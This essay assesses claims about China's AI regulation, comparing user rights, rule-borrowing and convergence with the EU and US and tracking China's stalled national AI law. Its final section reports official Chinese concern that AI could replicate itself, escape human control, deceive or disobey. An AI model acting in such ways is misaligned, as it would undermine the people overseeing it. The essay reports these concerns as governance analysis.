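According to CIGI's summary of the 2024 workshop, the government was preparing two wide-ranging AI statutes, the AI Law and the AI Model Law 2.0. This is misleading, because the Model Law was a template proposed by scholars and was never a government bill. The government did aim to pass a national AI law, but no official draft had appeared by mid-2026.

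Officials have since promised several times to work faster. In March 2026 the justice minister said the government would speed up its study of AI legislation that year. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised to speed up work on the AI law itself, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

The agency gave more detail on 3 November. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), an official promised faster progress on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Safety standards would cover the whole life of an AI system. The official gave no date for a draft, and Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

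Local governments are drafting AI laws ahead of national ones. Merits & Tree's digest lists draft regulations to promote the AI industry in Xiamen and Hangzhou, and Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state news magazine, presents local laws as a trial run for national rules. This resembles the start-up method, except that rules are tested in different cities rather than through successive versions of one regulation.

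The slow progress of the national law also weakens the workshop's explanation that regulators moved quickly because of one-party rule. If that were enough, the law should have come quickly too. More likely, the regulators were fast because the CAC can issue narrow rules with a few other ministries, while a comprehensive law has to settle which of them is in charge and how far safety should limit growth.

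The legislature's standing committee ended its session on 6 November, three days after the planning agency's promise, without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists what the committee adopted, including laws on Antarctic activities and water. The committee also ratified the agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

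## Comparison with the European Union and the United States

The reports that Alex He co-wrote contain five comparative claims, all from summaries of workshop discussions. Four are in He and Fay's report on the workshop of 28 November 2022. According to CIGI's summary, China borrowed extensively from the EU in governing AI, especially the idea of classifying AI by risk, and Chinese users had more rights over recommendation algorithms than users anywhere else. The summary also states that the West could learn from the Algorithm Provisions and that the Chinese, European and American systems of data governance were converging. The fifth is in CIGI's report on the workshop of 19 November 2024, by He, Kalash and Samson, according to which China's AI governance focuses "more on regime stability than safe algorithms".

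The 2024 statement mostly concerns a different matter from the earlier claims, so it retracts little of them. A law can let a shopper delete a profile keyword and also shield the party from criticism, and according to the 2022 summary, the Algorithm Provisions do both. The borrowing claim is about where a legal technique came from, not what the state uses it for. The convergence claim is about data, and the 2022 report doesn't extend it to AI. The 2024 statement is harder to reconcile with the idea that the West can learn from China's rules, unless Western governments copy only the consumer clauses.

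### User rights, one by one

The 2022 summary says the Chinese rules went much further than the EU's "at this time". The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, had entered into force only twelve days before the workshop. Its duties applied to the largest platforms from August 2023 and to most others from February 2024. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had applied since 2018. It let people see and erase their data and object to some profiling, but it had no specific rules for feeds.

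| Right or protection in China | Closest EU rule now | Which goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the algorithm and its basic principles | Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommendations (DSA, Article 27) | About equal, though the EU exempts small companies |
| Results that ignore personal characteristics | One option without profiling, on platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users (DSA, Article 38) | China, which has no size threshold |
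| Deleting profile keywords | Access, erasure and objection (GDPR, Articles 15, 17 and 21) | China for convenience, the EU for the range of data |
| Explanation when an algorithm has a major influence | Information about the logic of automated decisions, and human review (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | The EU |
| Complaints channel | Internal appeal against removals and demotions, then an outside dispute body (DSA, Articles 20 and 21) | The EU |
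| No unreasonable price differences based on habits | Sellers must disclose that they personalised a price (consumer law) | China |

On paper, China still has stronger rules on switching off personalisation and on pricing, while the EU has stronger rules on explanations and remedies. In February 2025 the EU's top court held that a company must explain an automated credit decision intelligibly, and that providing a formula isn't enough. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so the AI Act right is the least settled of the EU rights.

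The EU has also overtaken China in restricting sensitive profiling. China's regulators dropped their draft ban on discriminatory user tags. The DSA bars platforms from using data on ethnicity or religion to target advertising, and from showing children advertising based on profiling.

China also regulated the algorithms that manage delivery riders before the EU did. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires human review of important automated decisions, such as suspending a worker's account. The directive doesn't set delivery times, but it gives riders a way to challenge the software's decisions. Article 20 of China's Algorithm Provisions doesn't spell out how riders could do this.

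Rights also depend on who can enforce them. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, while the Algorithm Provisions cap fines at 100,000 yuan. In the Netherlands, a private campaign group, Bits of Freedom, rather than a regulator, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept resetting users' choice of a feed without profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to offer Dutch users such a feed and to keep it on once they choose it.

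The workshop's claim was therefore defensible in November 2022 if it meant users' rights against companies over their recommendations. It is now out of date as a general statement about users' rights. It never covered rights against the state, where Alex He's 2023 paper finds that China's privacy promises lack credibility.

### Borrowing from Europe

The claim that China borrowed from EU law is strongest for data regulation. Workshop participants saw a "clear family resemblance" between China's privacy law and the GDPR, in both aims and legal tools. For AI, China had only a draft EU law to borrow from in 2022, since the EU didn't adopt the AI Act until 2024.

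The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, as Zhou Li (2026) notes in *从技术变革到全球治理*, a Chinese commentary. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, imposes heavy duties on uses like hiring and lending, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems alone. It sets separate duties for very capable general-purpose models.

China's filing duty sorts services differently from the EU's AI Act, by whether they can sway public opinion. Software that ranks job applicants for an employer is high-risk in the EU because it can cost someone a job, but it probably needs no filing in China because it can't sway public opinion. The operator of a public chatbot that discusses the news very likely has to file and pass a security assessment in China, while under the AI Act it mainly has to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

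The wording of the regulations gives some support to the view that China borrowed from the EU. Article 23 of the Algorithm Provisions requires regulators to grade services by their influence on opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of data and degree of interference with behaviour. The Interim Measures also call for graded supervision. But China has graded computer systems by the harm their failure could do since at least 2007, under its cybersecurity scheme, so its regulators didn't need to take the general idea from the EU.

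The right to switch off personalisation also has both European and Chinese precedents. The Commission proposed its version in December 2020, eight months before the CAC's draft, but China's 2018 E-Commerce Law already required online shops that personalise search results to offer an alternative. The workshop's phrase "very clear" is too strong for the three AI regulations. European ideas probably influenced the drafters, but the drafters themselves devised the test that matters most in China.

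EU law also addresses influence over public opinion. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate, and the AI Act classifies systems meant to sway voters as high-risk. Neither law requires services to promote the government's values.

### Convergence

Workshop participants thought the three systems would converge because governments compete for the large profits that new technology creates. The EU had few technology giants and so began by regulating privacy and monopoly, whereas the United States had the giants and so favoured free data flows and light rules. China, like the United States, began with no general regime, but then moved towards a GDPR-style law. All three have since taken up antitrust and industrial policy, and participants expected them to end up with similar mixtures of policies after a period of friction. He and Fay repeat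 this prediction in their conclusion, so it is a little closer to their own view than the workshop's other claims.

The Next Web still describes three different models, in which data is a privacy right in the EU, a corporate asset in the United States and a factor of production in China. That doesn't refute a long-run forecast, since the workshop started from much the same contrast.

Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, offers better evidence against it. The essay complains that countries have no basis for recognising each other's algorithm audits, rules on cross-border data or systems for grading risk. It contrasts a Western focus on individual rights with developing countries' balance between individual and public interests, and opposes imposing a single regulatory template. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a July article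 on the journal's website, calls the EU's rules bad for innovation and the United States too lax about safety.

Alex He's latest writing also suggests that China and the West are not converging, at least in diplomacy. He argues that China's new international AI organisation advances "a competing vision" to Western frameworks built on shared values. He expects established Western powers to remain unpersuaded.

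Governments that compete abroad can still adopt similar rules at home, and labelling is the clearest case in AI. China's detailed labelling rules took effect in September 2025. The AI Act's duty to mark generated content and a similar California law were both due to apply from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed extra time under the Act for generators already on the market. The three governments reached similar rules because they face the same problem of fake content, which fits the workshop's idea that technology drives convergence better than the idea that one side copied another.

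### The United States

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026). In September, President Trump said the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order gave regulators 60 days to define the term, as a step towards bringing state rules under federal oversight. On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others agreed to a voluntary safety commitment, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

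The main dispute is whether Washington can preempt, or override, state AI laws. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would block such laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House offered to support online safety laws in exchange for preemption (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). States kept legislating anyway (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC contended that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

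State law is therefore the closest American equivalent to the three Chinese regulations, and it is patchy:

- **Disclosure.** California requires large AI image, video and audio generators to put hidden marks in their output and to offer users a visible label. Utah requires a business to admit that a customer is talking to AI if the customer asks.
- **Recommendation.** New York and California have passed laws that restrict addictive feeds for children unless a parent consents. Neither gives adults a general right to switch off personalisation.
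- **Chatbots.** Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a user could reasonably think otherwise. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind children to take breaks. Injured users can sue.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, which resembles the EU's high-risk category. The state postponed the law in 2025, and Addicting Info calls Colorado the test case in the fight with the federal government.

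The workshop's user-rights claim holds up better against the American record than against the EU's. Adults throughout China have a legal right to a feed without profiling, which adults in most American states lack. But American users can criticise the government on their feeds with far less legal risk. The US Supreme Court also indicated in 2024 that the way a platform curates its feed can be protected speech, so a duty to promote "mainstream" values, like the one in Article 6, would almost certainly fail in an American court. If Western countries want to borrow from China's rules, the right to delete profile keywords is a better candidate than Article 6.

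### Regime stability and catastrophic risk

CIGI's 2024 report links China's focus on regime stability to official concern about making language models available to everyone. It also describes much safety work that has little to do with censorship. Chinese researchers were studying biological and chemical misuse, methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and risks from AI self-awareness. Prominent experts wanted "red lines" that AI must never cross, and proposed that companies devote 10 to 20 percent of their resources to governance, safety and ethics.

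The two passages may come from different speakers, and the report doesn't reconcile them. On the AI panel, William Hannas of Georgetown University spoke about Chinese power and AI, and Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI spoke about the state of AI safety in China.

Official concern has grown since then. A framework issued in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might replicate itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the principle of "preventing loss of control", according to the Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (AsiaOne, 2026). China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025, listed among its aims setting early-warning thresholds for systems that pose catastrophic or existential risks, ChinaTalk reports. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 named deception and disobedience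 as risks of AI models, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a US research institute that wants international limits on AI, deliberately collected favourable quotations, so its collection shows that the concern exists but not how common it is.

Qing Yuan's November essay is more striking because of where it appeared. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Most of the essay is about international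 cooperation, and Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave room for industrial experiments.

Official statements, such as journal essays, don't bind companies. The frameworks are guidance, and China has no national AI law to give them force. The rules that affect companies most in practice, on filing and pre-release testing, focus mainly on political content. The closest thing to an exception is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026, though guidelines don't create penalties on their own. According to AsiaOne, the guidelines say that developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final decision.

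Outside China, the EU and California impose binding duties on catastrophic risk. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control under the EU's code of practice. California requires large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The US federal government relies on a voluntary commitment, so the same reply applies to it.

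The 2024 statement is therefore a fair description of what Chinese law requires of companies, but it poorly reflects what Chinese officials worry about. Concerns about regime stability and public safety also overlap. In September 2026 the state security minister warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid would threaten the party's hold on power and leave people without electricity, so a rule against it would serve both. The Carnegie Endowment's Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.
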